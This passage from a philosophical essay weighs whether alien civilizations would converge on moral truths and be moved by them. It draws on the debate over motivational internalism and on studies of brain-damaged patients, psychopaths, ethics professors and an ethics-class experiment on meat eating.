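These examples matter less for predicting what aliens are like. A species that ignored its injuries one day in seven would probably not last long, and a society of Caligulas would have trouble cooperating. A more worrying case is lion-like aliens who consistently deny that another male's cubs have any claim on them.

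Even for one person, it isn't clear what ideal reflection would be. Anti-realists often say that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), objects that there are many ways of idealising someone. We could imagine a woman as far more intelligent, as having lived for a thousand years, or as having heard all the arguments in a different order. These versions of her may disagree, and some may be so alien that she would see no reason to defer to them. Choosing between them requires a standard for which changes would improve her judgment and which would corrupt it. If that standard depends on her present attitudes, people with different attitudes will choose different procedures. If it is correct whatever anyone's attitudes are, the anti-realist has accepted the kind of objective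 standard that anti-realism was meant to avoid.

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a forum post, separates two empirical questions. One is whether some series of arguments would bring everyone to the same view. The other is whether it is the only series that people would accept. There might be several, each convincing at every step, that lead to different and equally stable conclusions. Humans could then all agree on one view even though different arguments could have led them all to another. An alien species might settle on one of the other conclusions even if it reasoned in much the same way.

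Future technology could make some of this testable. Forethought expects that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, with different starting points and methods. If one person's simulated selves disagreed, agreement between species would be unlikely.

### The free parameters

Forethought's main argument against convergence concerns what it calls free parameters, questions that a moral theory leaves open and that people must still answer before they can agree on what to do. Even two classical utilitarians may disagree about which experiences are best. People who are not classical utilitarians have more to settle:

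- which theory of welfare is correct, in precise detail
- whether anything besides welfare is good, such as beauty or untouched nature
- how to trade different goods against each other
- whether more of a good thing always adds the same amount of value, and if not, what mathematical function describes the decline

Reflection itself can be done in different ways. People must decide how to resolve conflicts among their values, how much weight to give intuition relative to simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

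Suppose two reflective people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all ten is only 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The argument is strong if morality has no independent truth and only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But the answers to some of the questions Forethought raises don't depend on a person's values. Which kind of brain produces a given experience with the fewest resources is a question for science and engineering, at least once people agree on a theory of consciousness, and we expect realists, anti-realists and aliens to reach the same answer. The difficulty is deciding which experiences are worth producing.

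Realists can reply that the calculation wrongly assumes that agreement on one question is independent of agreement on the next. If there are correct answers, and good reasoners tend to find them, then two people who reason well will agree on both questions for the same reason. Forethought's two possible sources of agreement, better arguments and the felt value of experience, would both have this effect. If people can feel how good an experience is, they can find out which kinds of bliss are best by trying them, without needing to debate it.

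The reply removes the theoretical objection to convergence, but we have little evidence of such a pull. Professional philosophers have spent their careers on the arguments and remain divided. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Nick Bostrom suggests that the human brain may be unsuited to philosophy, so that our greatest philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, the arguments may be decisive and we may be unable to see it. That would give us more hope that cleverer aliens would converge, but it would also make agreement and disagreement among humans nearly worthless as evidence.

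The pull toward shared values would need to be precise as well as strong. Direct experience might convince everyone that bliss is better than agony without settling how many hours of mild contentment are worth one hour of ecstasy. Two civilizations that answered that question differently could design very different futures.

### Whether disagreement counts against realism

Many philosophers think moral realism would be in doubt if moral disagreements survived reflection. Hassan uses the name "Convergence Thesis" for the claim that realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements, meaning ones that would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Under this thesis, a single lasting dispute, such as whether to give away 20% or 30% of one's salary, would not be enough to make realism false. Smith, Parfit and Huemer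 accept something like the thesis, while Sarah McGrath rejects it.

Rejecting it is a good way to defend realism, because a moral claim can be true even if some excellent reasoners never accept it. But a realist who does this can no longer use realism to predict what aliens will believe. If ideal human reasoners could disagree forever about a moral truth, the existence step would hold, but the discovery step would fail for both humans and aliens.

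Hassan argues against the opposite inference, from agreement to realism. Huemer says that if disagreement would be evidence against realism, then agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan replies that conformity, coercion and social function can all produce agreement where there is no truth to discover. He applies this conclusion only to ordinary people and does not address moral philosophers.

Huemer is right about the logic if both sides are talking about the same group of people. If failing to converge would lower the probability of realism, then converging must raise it, if only slightly. But Hassan is right that the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose, for illustration, that we give realism a probability of 0.5, and that human societies have a 90% chance of converging if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false, because the other causes would probably bring them together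 anyway. Observing convergence would then raise the probability of realism only to about 0.53, while observing a failure to converge would lower it to about 0.33.

Hassan also goes a little too far in saying that the mere possibility of other explanations undermines Huemer's argument. Almost any evidence can be explained in other ways, and what matters is how likely those explanations are. His request for detailed history is better justified. To use the decline of slavery as evidence of moral insight, we would need to know how many people changed their minds because of good arguments, and how many because of laws, naval force or the price of sugar.

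### From one species to many

For predicting what aliens would value, a survey of 406,185 people is a sample of only one species. It can provide evidence about how moral beliefs vary among humans, but it doesn't directly measure how they vary between species.

Disagreement among reflective humans would be stronger evidence about aliens than agreement would. If fully reflective humans still disagreed about fundamental values, despite having the same evolved emotions and much of the same history, it would be surprising if humans and aliens all agreed. But if reflective humans did agree, the cause might be something they don't share with other species. Conformity could explain agreement among humans, but not between civilizations that have never been in contact, and a common human psychology would have no effect on minds that lack it. Economic development might have some influence on aliens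 too, since any species that builds spacecraft must first have industrialized, but its effects on values have differed even between Europe and Asia.

Huemer's mechanism is a better candidate because it requires only that some individuals reason better than others and can persuade them. A species might not meet even these conditions. If its members were nearly identical, like the workers in a hive, few would reason better than the rest, and a society that ignored its best thinkers would not benefit from them.

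The most informative human evidence about aliens would come from societies that started with very different values, had no contact with each other, and changed their minds because of good arguments. Sobel asked Smith for a series of cases in which radically different cultures had converged for the right reasons. Most of the abolitions and reforms in Huemer's history happened in the last two or three centuries, when the societies involved were already trading with one another, conquering one another and reading one another's books.

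## Testing whether moral judgment must motivate

Suppose that an alien species has discovered the moral truth. Its philosophers can explain why it is wrong to kill intelligent creatures for convenience, and they apply their principles correctly to cases no human has considered. The species then dismantles an inhabited moon for building material. Its philosophers record that this was wrong, but neither they nor anyone else in the species felt any reluctance about it.

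Most motivational internalists would deny that these philosophers sincerely judged the project wrong, because none of them had any motive to spare the moon. Externalists think the philosophers could have sincerely judged it wrong without such a motive. Whether this disagreement matters for predicting how aliens would behave depends on the version of internalism, and on whether that version is a claim about minds or about words.

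### The versions of internalism

Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, start with the simplest version of the claim, which holds that, necessarily, anyone who judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. The words "at least some" matter because, if a moral judgment had to bring enough motivation to produce action, nobody could act against their conscience. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, rejects that stronger view as plainly false and defends the weaker one. On that view, someone who thinks they ought to donate blood must have some desire to do so, but their fear of needles may win. Similarly, the aliens would satisfy the requirement even if they dismantled the moon, as long as they felt a brief pang of regret first.

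A motive is also different from a reason. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, distinguish internalism from moral rationalism, the view that anyone with a moral obligation has a reason to fulfil it. A smoker can have an excellent reason to give up cigarettes and no wish to do so. Likewise, even if the aliens had a decisive reason to spare the moon, we can't infer that they had any inclination to.

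Depression is a difficulty for the simplest version. A severely depressed man may still think he ought to visit his sick brother, yet feel no motivation to go, or to do anything else. Internalists can reply that he has a motive too weak for him to notice. Park, in *Defusing counterexamples against motivational internalism*, gives a similar answer for people who have competing desires, arguing that those desires hide the moral motive without removing it. But it is hard to distinguish a motive that nobody can detect from no motive at all, and many internalists have weakened their claim instead:

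- Conditional on rationality: a moral judgment motivates anyone who is practically rational. Faraci and McPherson make this more precise by requiring only structural rationality, which means that a person's attitudes fit together coherently.
- Conditional on psychological normality: a moral judgment motivates anyone who is psychologically normal. "Normal" here doesn't mean "common". The idea is that we can make sense of an unmotivated judge only as a departure from a pattern in which judgment and motive go together.
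- Communal: someone can make moral judgments all their life without feeling any motivation, provided that they belong to a community in which such judgments generally do motivate.

### How a belief could produce a motive

Internalism appears to give realists the motivation step, but it also threatens the existence step because beliefs and desires differ in a way that Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with two shopping lists. A shopper carries a list of what to buy, and a detective following him lists what he does buy. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he should change the basket, whereas the detective should change her list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. On the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, people act only when they have both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

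If moral judgments always motivate, and beliefs never motivate without a desire, the simplest explanation is that moral judgments are something like desires rather than beliefs, as noncognitivists think. If so, aliens who share our morality share our attitudes rather than knowledge of the same facts. A realist who wants to rely on internalism must therefore explain how a belief can guarantee a motive.

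Some philosophers reject the Humean theory. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions two alternatives, that beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves and that moral judgments combine features of beliefs and desires. Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* contains the best-known argument for the first. Nagel accepts that whenever people act for a reason, we can say that they had a desire to act. But some desires, such as hunger, just come over us, while we have others because we recognise a reason. A woman who will be in Italy in six weeks has a reason to learn Italian now, even if the language doesn't interest her yet. She may come to want to learn it because she sees this reason, in which case the reason explains the desire.

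Nagel thinks she can respond in this way because she understands that the present is only one moment in her life and that later moments are equally real. He thinks altruism works similarly. Someone who understands that they are one person among others who are equally real can see another person's pain as a reason to act, and this can move them without a prior desire to help.

The argument would apply to aliens too. A species can't build a starship without planning far ahead, so its members presumably respond to their future interests. But a Humean can answer that evolution gave them a standing desire for their own future welfare, and selection would favour that desire much more than equal concern for strangers. Nagel gives a good reason to think that a belief could create a desire without help from an earlier desire, but it is harder to show that this would happen in every mind. Nagel might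 say that the aliens had not fully grasped the reality of the moon's inhabitants, but the aliens could still know enough about those inhabitants to predict everything they did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes a different idea, that rightness and goodness themselves have the power to motivate us when we grasp them. They would then presumably motivate any species that could grasp them. J. L. Mackie, who attacked this idea in 1977, thought such properties would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

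### Smith's fetishism argument

Michael Smith's main argument for internalism starts from an ordinary change of mind. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, sets it out using a voter who has always supported the libertarian party. A friend convinces the voter that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and the voter becomes motivated to do so. Smith argues as follows:

1. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too.
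2. Internalists can explain this. A judgment about what is right motivates anyone who is practically rational, so the new judgment brings a new motive with it.
3. Externalists think the judgment guarantees no motive, so they must appeal to a desire that the voter already had. It can't be the desire to vote libertarian, because that would produce the wrong vote. It must be a desire to do whatever is right, which is a desire to do right *de dicto*.
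4. If that desire explains all of the voter's moral motivation, the voter wants to perform particular right acts only as a means to doing right. But good people care directly about their families, their friends and justice. A man who saves his wife instead of a stranger only because he wants to do what is right does not care about her as he should. Smith calls this attitude a moral fetish.
5. Externalists therefore give a false account of good people.

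Russ Shafer-Landau replied in 1998 that externalists don't ordinarily have to attribute this desire to good people, and that people who have it can still be good.

Faraci and McPherson's account of ordinary motives supports the first reply. Most good people are kind and reasonably prudent, care about particular individuals, and want to be able to justify what they do. When they become convinced that they ought to do something, at least one of these motives usually favours it. The account also explains why some moral judgments don't motivate. Vegan philosophers often meet people who sincerely agree that they ought to be vegan but feel no motivation to change. Animal suffering is distant and drinking milk feels harmless, so the usual motives don't arise. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir points out that the strength and resilience of moral motivation vary a great deal between people, as we would expect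 if it came from a mixture of motives like these.

Lillehammer defends the second reply with two cases. In the first, a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She doesn't currently care about her husband's feelings, but she thinks an affair would be wrong and wants to do what is right, so she goes home. In the second, a father learns that his son has committed murder and will be executed if reported. The father thinks he ought to go to the police, so he does. It would be strange to think less of him because he lacked a direct desire to send his son to his death.

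James Dreier suggested another way to avoid the fetish. Good people might have a second-order desire to come to care about whatever is right. A new moral belief would lead someone with this desire to acquire a new concern, which could then motivate them directly. *The Possibility of Amoralism* (2003) also uses Smith's example against internalism, arguing that internalists can't explain the effort of will it takes to change one's motives after a change of mind.

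These replies defeat the argument. Smith is right that a person whose only moral motive was to do right *de dicto* would be somewhat cold, but externalists can say that good people have many other motives, with this one as a backup.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would also tell us little about aliens, because its first step concerns people who are already good and strong-willed. It does, however, draw attention to a motive that a civilization would need, the desire to do right *de dicto*. Ordinary kindness can help people act on moral discoveries that resemble what they already care about. But if the moral truth is as strange as Forethought expects, kindness and family feeling may not support it, and the *de dicto* desire could be the only motive that does.

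The desire to do whatever one judges right is dangerous in a civilization with false moral beliefs. Lillehammer imagines someone who becomes convinced that morality requires drowning disabled babies, and argues that this person need not be irrational if the belief doesn't motivate them. Someone who acted on their moral judgments, whatever they were, would have a different kind of fetish. Darwin's bees would do less harm if their moral beliefs sometimes failed to motivate them.

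### The amoralist and the inverted commas

Externalists rely mainly on examples of amoralists. Svavarsdóttir describes a man called Patrick, who could help a victim of political persecution at no apparent risk to himself. A woman who has taken risks to help such a victim tells him he is morally obligated to help. Patrick agrees that he is, but can't be bothered. The story seems perfectly intelligible, and if Patrick is conceivable, unconditional internalism is false.

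The standard internalist reply comes from R. M. Hare. A visitor to a brutal town might write that "justice" there involves many public beatings, using inverted commas to show that the word expresses the town's opinion and not the visitor's. On this interpretation, when Patrick says that he has an "obligation", he means only that other people would say he has one, which is a claim about society and not a moral judgment.

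David Brink, the externalist whom Lenman mainly opposes, complains that this reply doesn't take the amoralist seriously. Lenman answers that anyone who insists that a true amoralist is conceivable is simply asserting externalism. He also warns that many supposed amoralists are only partly indifferent. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong but swears constantly may still bring up their children not to swear. Likewise, if the alien ethicists taught their young to leave inhabited moons alone, they would have some moral motivation after all.

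An amoralist could disagree with everyone else about what is wrong, which seems to be a problem for Hare's reply. Lenman compares such a person to an atheist who thinks, perhaps correctly, that they understand Scripture better than believers do. The comparison works for small disagreements within an established moral code, but poorly for the alien ethicists, who correct everyone's opinions, including those of people who care about morality. They can't be reporting what others call "wrong" if nobody else has thought of the case.

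Smith has a reply that suits them better. His example is a person blind from birth who uses colour words perfectly with the help of a device that detects colours and signals them through the skin. Philosophers disagree about whether this person has really mastered colour words, so perfect usage doesn't settle whether someone has mastered a word. Smith thinks the same is true of an amoralist's moral words. If so, the alien ethicists may lack our concept of wrongness even though they never misapply the word. But we could still rely on their treatises to learn what is right, just as we could rely on the blind person to sort our paint.

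Svavarsdóttir also argues that the burden of proof falls on internalists. When someone seems to make a moral judgment but shows no sign of motivation, there are several possible explanations, and anyone who rules one out in advance should say why. Most people outside philosophy seem willing to allow that someone can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. Bedke (2008), in *Moral judgment purposivism*, cites a study by Shaun Nichols in which most participants said that a psychopath who admitted that hurting others was wrong, but didn't care, really understood that it was wrong. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, nevertheless maintains that amoralism gives internalists no reason even to modify their view. Nichols's result is evidence about how people use "understand" and "wrong", which matters if internalism is a claim about our concepts, but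 it doesn't show how common such psychopaths are.

### A planet of amoralists

Even if there can be one amoralist among people who care about morality, it doesn't follow that there can be a whole society of them. Lenman imagines a planet called Amorality whose universities employ "moral scientists" to discover the moral facts. Everybody finds the results interesting, as people here do astrophysics, but nobody's desires or actions change. Lenman considers this story preposterous. Inverted-commas judgments depend on other people's sincere moral judgments, and nobody on Amorality makes those.

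Lenman adds a comparison with food. Suppose the inhabitants never eat, and their scientists study a chemical property that happens to belong to all and only the things humans find delicious. A human chef would be delighted with their data, but the scientists would not be studying deliciousness, because they have no concept of it. Lenman thinks they can know everything about the property except that the food is yummy.

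This comparison doesn't support realism as well as realists need. Deliciousness depends on the tastes of those who eat, so we should expect creatures without taste to miss something. But moral realists think wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's responses. If they are right, it isn't obvious what the moral scientists have failed to discover.

Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele answered Lenman with a planet called Alpha, whose inhabitants evolved a strong disposition to want to do what they ought to do. A catastrophe then leaves all of them too listless to care. They seem to go on making moral judgments without any motivation to act on them. Bedke accepts this but points out that their judgments still have a history of guiding conduct, and proposes a case without that history. The residents of Amoralsville, perhaps on another planet, keep contracts and respect property only because a dictator punishes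 them severely if they don't. They pick up human radio broadcasts, learn our moral vocabulary, and start a kind of fad for classifying acts as right or wrong. They apply the words correctly but never care about the result. Bedke thinks they don't make genuine moral judgments.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Internalists Beware*, give the best reason to distrust this intuition. They ask what we would say if our own species turned out to be like this. Their "cynical hypothesis" is that humans never act from moral motives. Under this hypothesis, people track right and wrong because this helps them cooperate, and they follow their moral opinions only to appear moral to others and to themselves. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the hypothesis is probably false. But if scientists established it, we would conclude that moral opinions motivate people less directly than we had thought, not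 that nobody had ever believed murder was wrong.

They explain the contrast with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If explorers found reptiles in a remote jungle that looked exactly like tigers, we would say that they weren't tigers. But if all the animals we have ever called tigers turned out to be reptiles, we would say that tigers are reptiles. So the word's meaning doesn't exclude reptiles, and we reject the jungle animals because they differ from the tigers we know. Similarly, we may refuse to credit the residents of Amoralsville with moral judgments because we assume that human moral judgments motivate. Our refusal would then be evidence of what we believe about humans, but not of whether such aliens could exist.

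### A dispute about minds or about words

Eggers writes in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* that Hume seems to have been making a psychological observation, while present-day internalists usually make a claim about the concept of moral judgment. Jon Tresan has shown how large the difference is. On one understanding of the word, a planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because we don't call something a planet unless it does. A planet that drifted away would lose the name without changing inside. Similarly, a moral judgment could be an ordinary belief that we call a "moral judgment" only when a suitable motive accompanies it. Internalism would then be true, but it wouldn't limit what anyone could know without caring about it.

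Dung likewise points out that strong internalists usually accept that someone could be a professor of moral philosophy with an excellent theoretical understanding of the subject and still have no wish to behave morally. They only deny that this person's statements express genuine moral judgments.

The choice of words makes no difference to the final forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of alien civilizations come to state and apply the moral truths correctly, and that half of these are motivated by them. Then 30% of all alien civilizations both apply the moral truths correctly and are motivated by them, whichever words we use.

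| How we count "believing the moral truth" | Discovery | Motivation, given discovery | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist: stating and applying the truths is enough | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Internalist: a motive is also necessary | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Internalism makes the motivation step certain only by making the discovery step harder. Combining 0.6 from the first row, because aliens are clever, with 1 from the second, because moral judgment necessarily motivates, would wrongly double the chance of convergence in motive without any change in the aliens.

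Not all internalist claims are verbal in this way. Nagel's argument, if it works, concerns what recognizing a reason can do in a mind. John McDowell and others hold that fully perceiving what is right motivates a person to do it, so anyone who lacks the motive also lacks the perception. We could test this claim if the missing perception caused mistakes, since unmotivated ethicists would then misjudge difficult cases. The alien philosophers make no such mistakes. A defender of McDowell could reply that such aliens are impossible, which is a real prediction. The defender could instead say that the aliens still fail to "see" something that affects neither their theories nor their verdicts, but this is hard to distinguish from redefining "see".

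Philosophers may also disagree because they have different concepts of moral judgment. Björklund and colleagues mention this suggestion, which would make internalism true of some people's concept and externalism true of others'. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, suggests that the debate may be moot because moral judgments might not form a distinct kind of mental state.

### What each version implies about the alien ethicists

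Unconditional internalism implies that the aliens who dismantled the moon did not judge that doing so was wrong. On this view, they had another mental state that led them to write the same sentences and draw the same inferences. We could call it a "schmoral" judgment, but the new name changes nothing about the moon or its inhabitants.

The conditional versions leave open whether the aliens meet the condition. In a separate paper about the Daleks, Lenman presents a dilemma for versions that appeal to rationality. If rationality requires little more than consistency, it is implausible that every rational being would share our moral concerns, since Daleks can be brilliant logicians. If rationality includes a proper response to moral considerations, rational aliens would share our concerns, but we would have no reason to expect aliens to be rational in this sense, which might depend on having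 had the right upbringing.

Faraci and McPherson's structural rationality looks more promising because it doesn't include any moral content. It does seem incoherent to conclude that you ought to do something, all things considered, and then have no motivation to do it. But the alien ethicists can avoid this incoherence by saying that morality requires them to spare the moon, but that what they ought to do, all things considered, is build the fleet. They would be incoherent only if they also thought that moral requirements always settle what one ought to do, and a clever species could deny this.

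If the condition is psychological normality, the claim's prediction depends on whose psychology sets the standard. If the standard is human, the aliens may be abnormal, and the conditional claim then makes no prediction about them. If the standard is their own, and they have never been moved by moral considerations, they are normal but still unmotivated. The conditional internalist must then say that they don't make moral judgments, just as the unconditional internalist does.

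Communal internalism can distinguish aliens from human-descended civilizations in an odd way that would be of no use to an observer on the threatened moon. On a weaker version that Faraci and McPherson describe, a community that once had moral motivation can lose it and keep its moral concepts. Our descendants could edit sympathy and guilt out of their brains but continue to write excellent ethics. They would still make moral judgments because their ancestors cared, whereas an alien species with exactly the same kind of brain but no such ancestors would not.

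Externalists can take all these cases at face value. On their view, the aliens know what is right, and whether they care about it is a contingent fact about their psychology. Brink nevertheless thinks moral beliefs reliably motivate humans because of human nature and what morality is about. If morality largely concerns welfare and cooperation, creatures who depend on one another will usually have some reason to care about it.

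Evolution might also link moral judgment to motivation in alien species. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* proposes that humans needed normative concepts, such as "ought", to shape their motives for planning and cooperation. Bedke likewise argues that moral judgments evolved to motivate people, although they can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump blood. Any species that builds starships must also plan and cooperate, so it will probably have some concept like "ought" that influences what its members do.

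Even if the aliens have an "ought" that motivates them, they may not apply it to the moral truth. They might use it for contracts, promises and duties to the hive, while their ethicists use a different word for what their theories show to be right. Whether the motivating "ought" also covers what is right may depend on how the species discovered ethics. A species that arrived at equal concern by gradually extending its sympathy would already have much of the motive to act on it, while one that derived the same principle from abstract theory might have none, even though its theory could be just as good.

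## Measuring how far moral knowledge changes human conduct

Some people may resemble the alien ethicists who recorded that dismantling the moon was wrong but felt no reluctance about it. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. He could still talk and reason afterwards, but people who knew him thought his character had changed for the worse. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues later studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower front of the brain. *Moral judgment and motivation*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents Gage and these patients as an empirical challenge to unconditional internalism.

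One patient, whom Damasio calls Elliot, lost part of this region when surgeons removed a tumour. His intelligence stayed above average, and he did well on a standard interview about moral dilemmas, but he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. Most people sweat when they look at disturbing pictures, but Damasio's team found that such patients didn't.

The philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against internalism in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). The patients learned moral concepts normally before their injuries and still give correct answers about what one ought to do, so Roskies credits them with moral beliefs. She takes their conduct and the missing bodily response as evidence that these beliefs no longer motivate them. She argues that internalists must either weaken their claim so much to fit the patients that it becomes uninteresting,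 or accept that the patients refute it.

Michael Cholbi replied that the patients have no moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that Cholbi can't explain their behaviour without attributing moral beliefs to them. Kennett and Fine, in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, also deny that the evidence undermines internalism. Elliot's case gives the critics some support. After listing many sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Someone who can list the options but can't settle on one may not have reached a judgment about what he ought to do, in which case he has no such judgment to motivate him. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with this kind of damage were also unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to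 save several, so their moral judgments aren't entirely normal either.

Not sweating is weak evidence of missing motivation, since people can want to keep a promise without sweating over it. A man who ruins his own finances also has trouble acting on many of his judgments, not just the moral ones. I don't think the patients refute internalism, but they do show that someone can pass a verbal test of moral reasoning and still be unable to act on it.

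### Psychopaths

Psychopaths, who tend to be callous, manipulative and free of guilt, seem closer to the philosophers' amoralist. Psychologists have tested their moral understanding with a task first used with children. Most young children distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with permission. If psychopaths can't make this distinction, they may lack moral concepts, in which case internalists have no counterexample to explain.

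In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals. The psychopaths failed to draw the distinction, but unexpectedly, they said that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules. When explaining why an act was wrong, the psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other inmates did.

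Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this incentive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners, who varied in how psychopathic they were, that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of any rules, and asked which ones. Exaggerating no longer helped, because prisoners could label only half the acts this way. Their overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but some components of psychopathy did, as did intelligence. The design's weakness is that a prisoner could do well by knowing which acts *other people* consider wrong, and internalists already accept that an amoralist can know this.

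A Dutch team gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and found that the groups judged the dilemmas in much the same way. The team concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* argues the opposite, that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and use moral language to manipulate people or to fit in. The similar judgments fit both views, so more studies of this kind are unlikely to settle which is right. On either view, some people seem able to sort right actions from wrong ones fairly well but show little sign of it in their conduct.

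### People who study ethics for a living

Psychopaths are rare, and a civilization's conduct depends more on its ordinary members. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) asked whether professors who specialize in ethics behave better than other professors. In early 2009 they sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The professors first rated various kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then reported what they did themselves.

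| Attitude or reported conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Regularly donating blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or early 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Giving a tenth of one's income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
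| Average share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the two groups differed much less in whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal. The gap between opinion and behavior was wider in some smaller groups. Twenty-two of 27 women philosophers born in 1960 or later condemned eating meat, compared with 3 of 41 men outside philosophy born before 1960. Yet 38% of these women had eaten it at their last evening meal, almost exactly the same percentage as everyone else.

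It is tempting to conclude that moral opinions about meat are idle, but the survey doesn't show that. Across all three groups, 27% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of the rest. Suppose that condemning meat really does lower a person's chance of eating it by these 20 points. The share who condemned it was 41 points higher among ethicists than among professors outside philosophy, so we would expect the ethicists' figure for the last meal to be lower by

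0.41 × 20 ≈ 8 points,

and it was in fact 8 points lower. A survey of this size can't reliably distinguish a gap of 8 points from chance. The result is therefore compatible with moral belief having a moderate effect on each person who holds it. It is also compatible with belief having no effect, since people who don't much like meat may find it easier to condemn. Nor do the other philosophers fit the calculation well, because they condemned meat less often than the ethicists did and ate slightly less of it.

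The survey probably understates how much meat professors eat. Of those who said they ate it at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the night before, when we would expect at most about 14%. Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore also measured some conduct directly. Between 83% and 85% of each group said it was bad not to answer students' emails consistently, so the researchers sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Professors who condemned not answering replied to 63% of these emails, and the others replied to 61%. Of the 122 professors who received all three emails and claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all three. Some later said that by "student" they had meant a student whose name they recognised, which may explain part of the gap between their claims and their conduct.

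The ethicists set a higher standard for charitable giving in their profession than the other professors did, but gave about as much as professors outside philosophy. Ethicists' views on how much a typical colleague should give also correlated less strongly with their own giving (0.33) than those of professors outside philosophy did (0.62). The researchers offered half of the people they invited a $10 donation to a charity of the invitee's choice for completing the survey. The offer did not change the ethicists' response rate, which was 59% with or without it.

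In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview of this and their other studies, Schwitzgebel and Rust report that ethicists' conduct is on average indistinguishable from other professors'. They vote about as often, and their colleagues don't rate them as morally better. Ethics books also seem to go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. When other researchers repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on nearly every issue. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists condemned more strongly and reported doing less.

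These comparisons assume that ethicists differ from other professors only in how much they reflect on morality. Schwitzgebel and Rust point out that this may be false. If people with weak moral feelings are drawn to ethics as a puzzle, studying it may have improved their conduct to the average. Reflection might also help some people see their duties and others find excuses, so that the effects cancel out. The surveys give good reason to doubt that ethicists behave better than other professors, but they don't show how the same people would have behaved if they had chosen another field.

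### A class about eating meat

Experiments can test whether ethics classes change students' conduct. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the earlier studies, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. They suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but there were too few to support a conclusion.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a much larger experiment at the University of California, Riverside, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating animals, expected students to buy less meat after studying the ethics of eating it, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because of what he had found among professors.

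The experiment began with 1,332 students in four large introductory classes. For one week, about half of the discussion groups read an article arguing that eating meat is unethical, while the rest read one about charity, arguing that it is unethical to spend money on luxuries instead of saving lives. Each group discussed its article for fifty minutes, and its members could also watch a video on the same subject. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those in the charity groups.

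The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude small snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. The reduction seems to have lasted at least several weeks, so Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong.

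The study had some flaws. The assignment of students to topics was only partly random, and every teaching assistant who taught the meat sessions was a vegetarian. The researchers had also sent each student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of the voucher purchases in each group contained no meat or fish. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect of six percentage points.

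A more important doubt is whether new moral beliefs caused the change. Suppose that they did, and that only the students whom the class had persuaded bought less meat. The share who condemned factory-farmed meat was 14 points higher in the meat groups, and the share of purchases containing meat fell by 6.3 points before rounding. If purchases were spread evenly among students, each newly persuaded student would have had to cut the meat share of their purchases by

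6.3 / 0.14 = 45 points,

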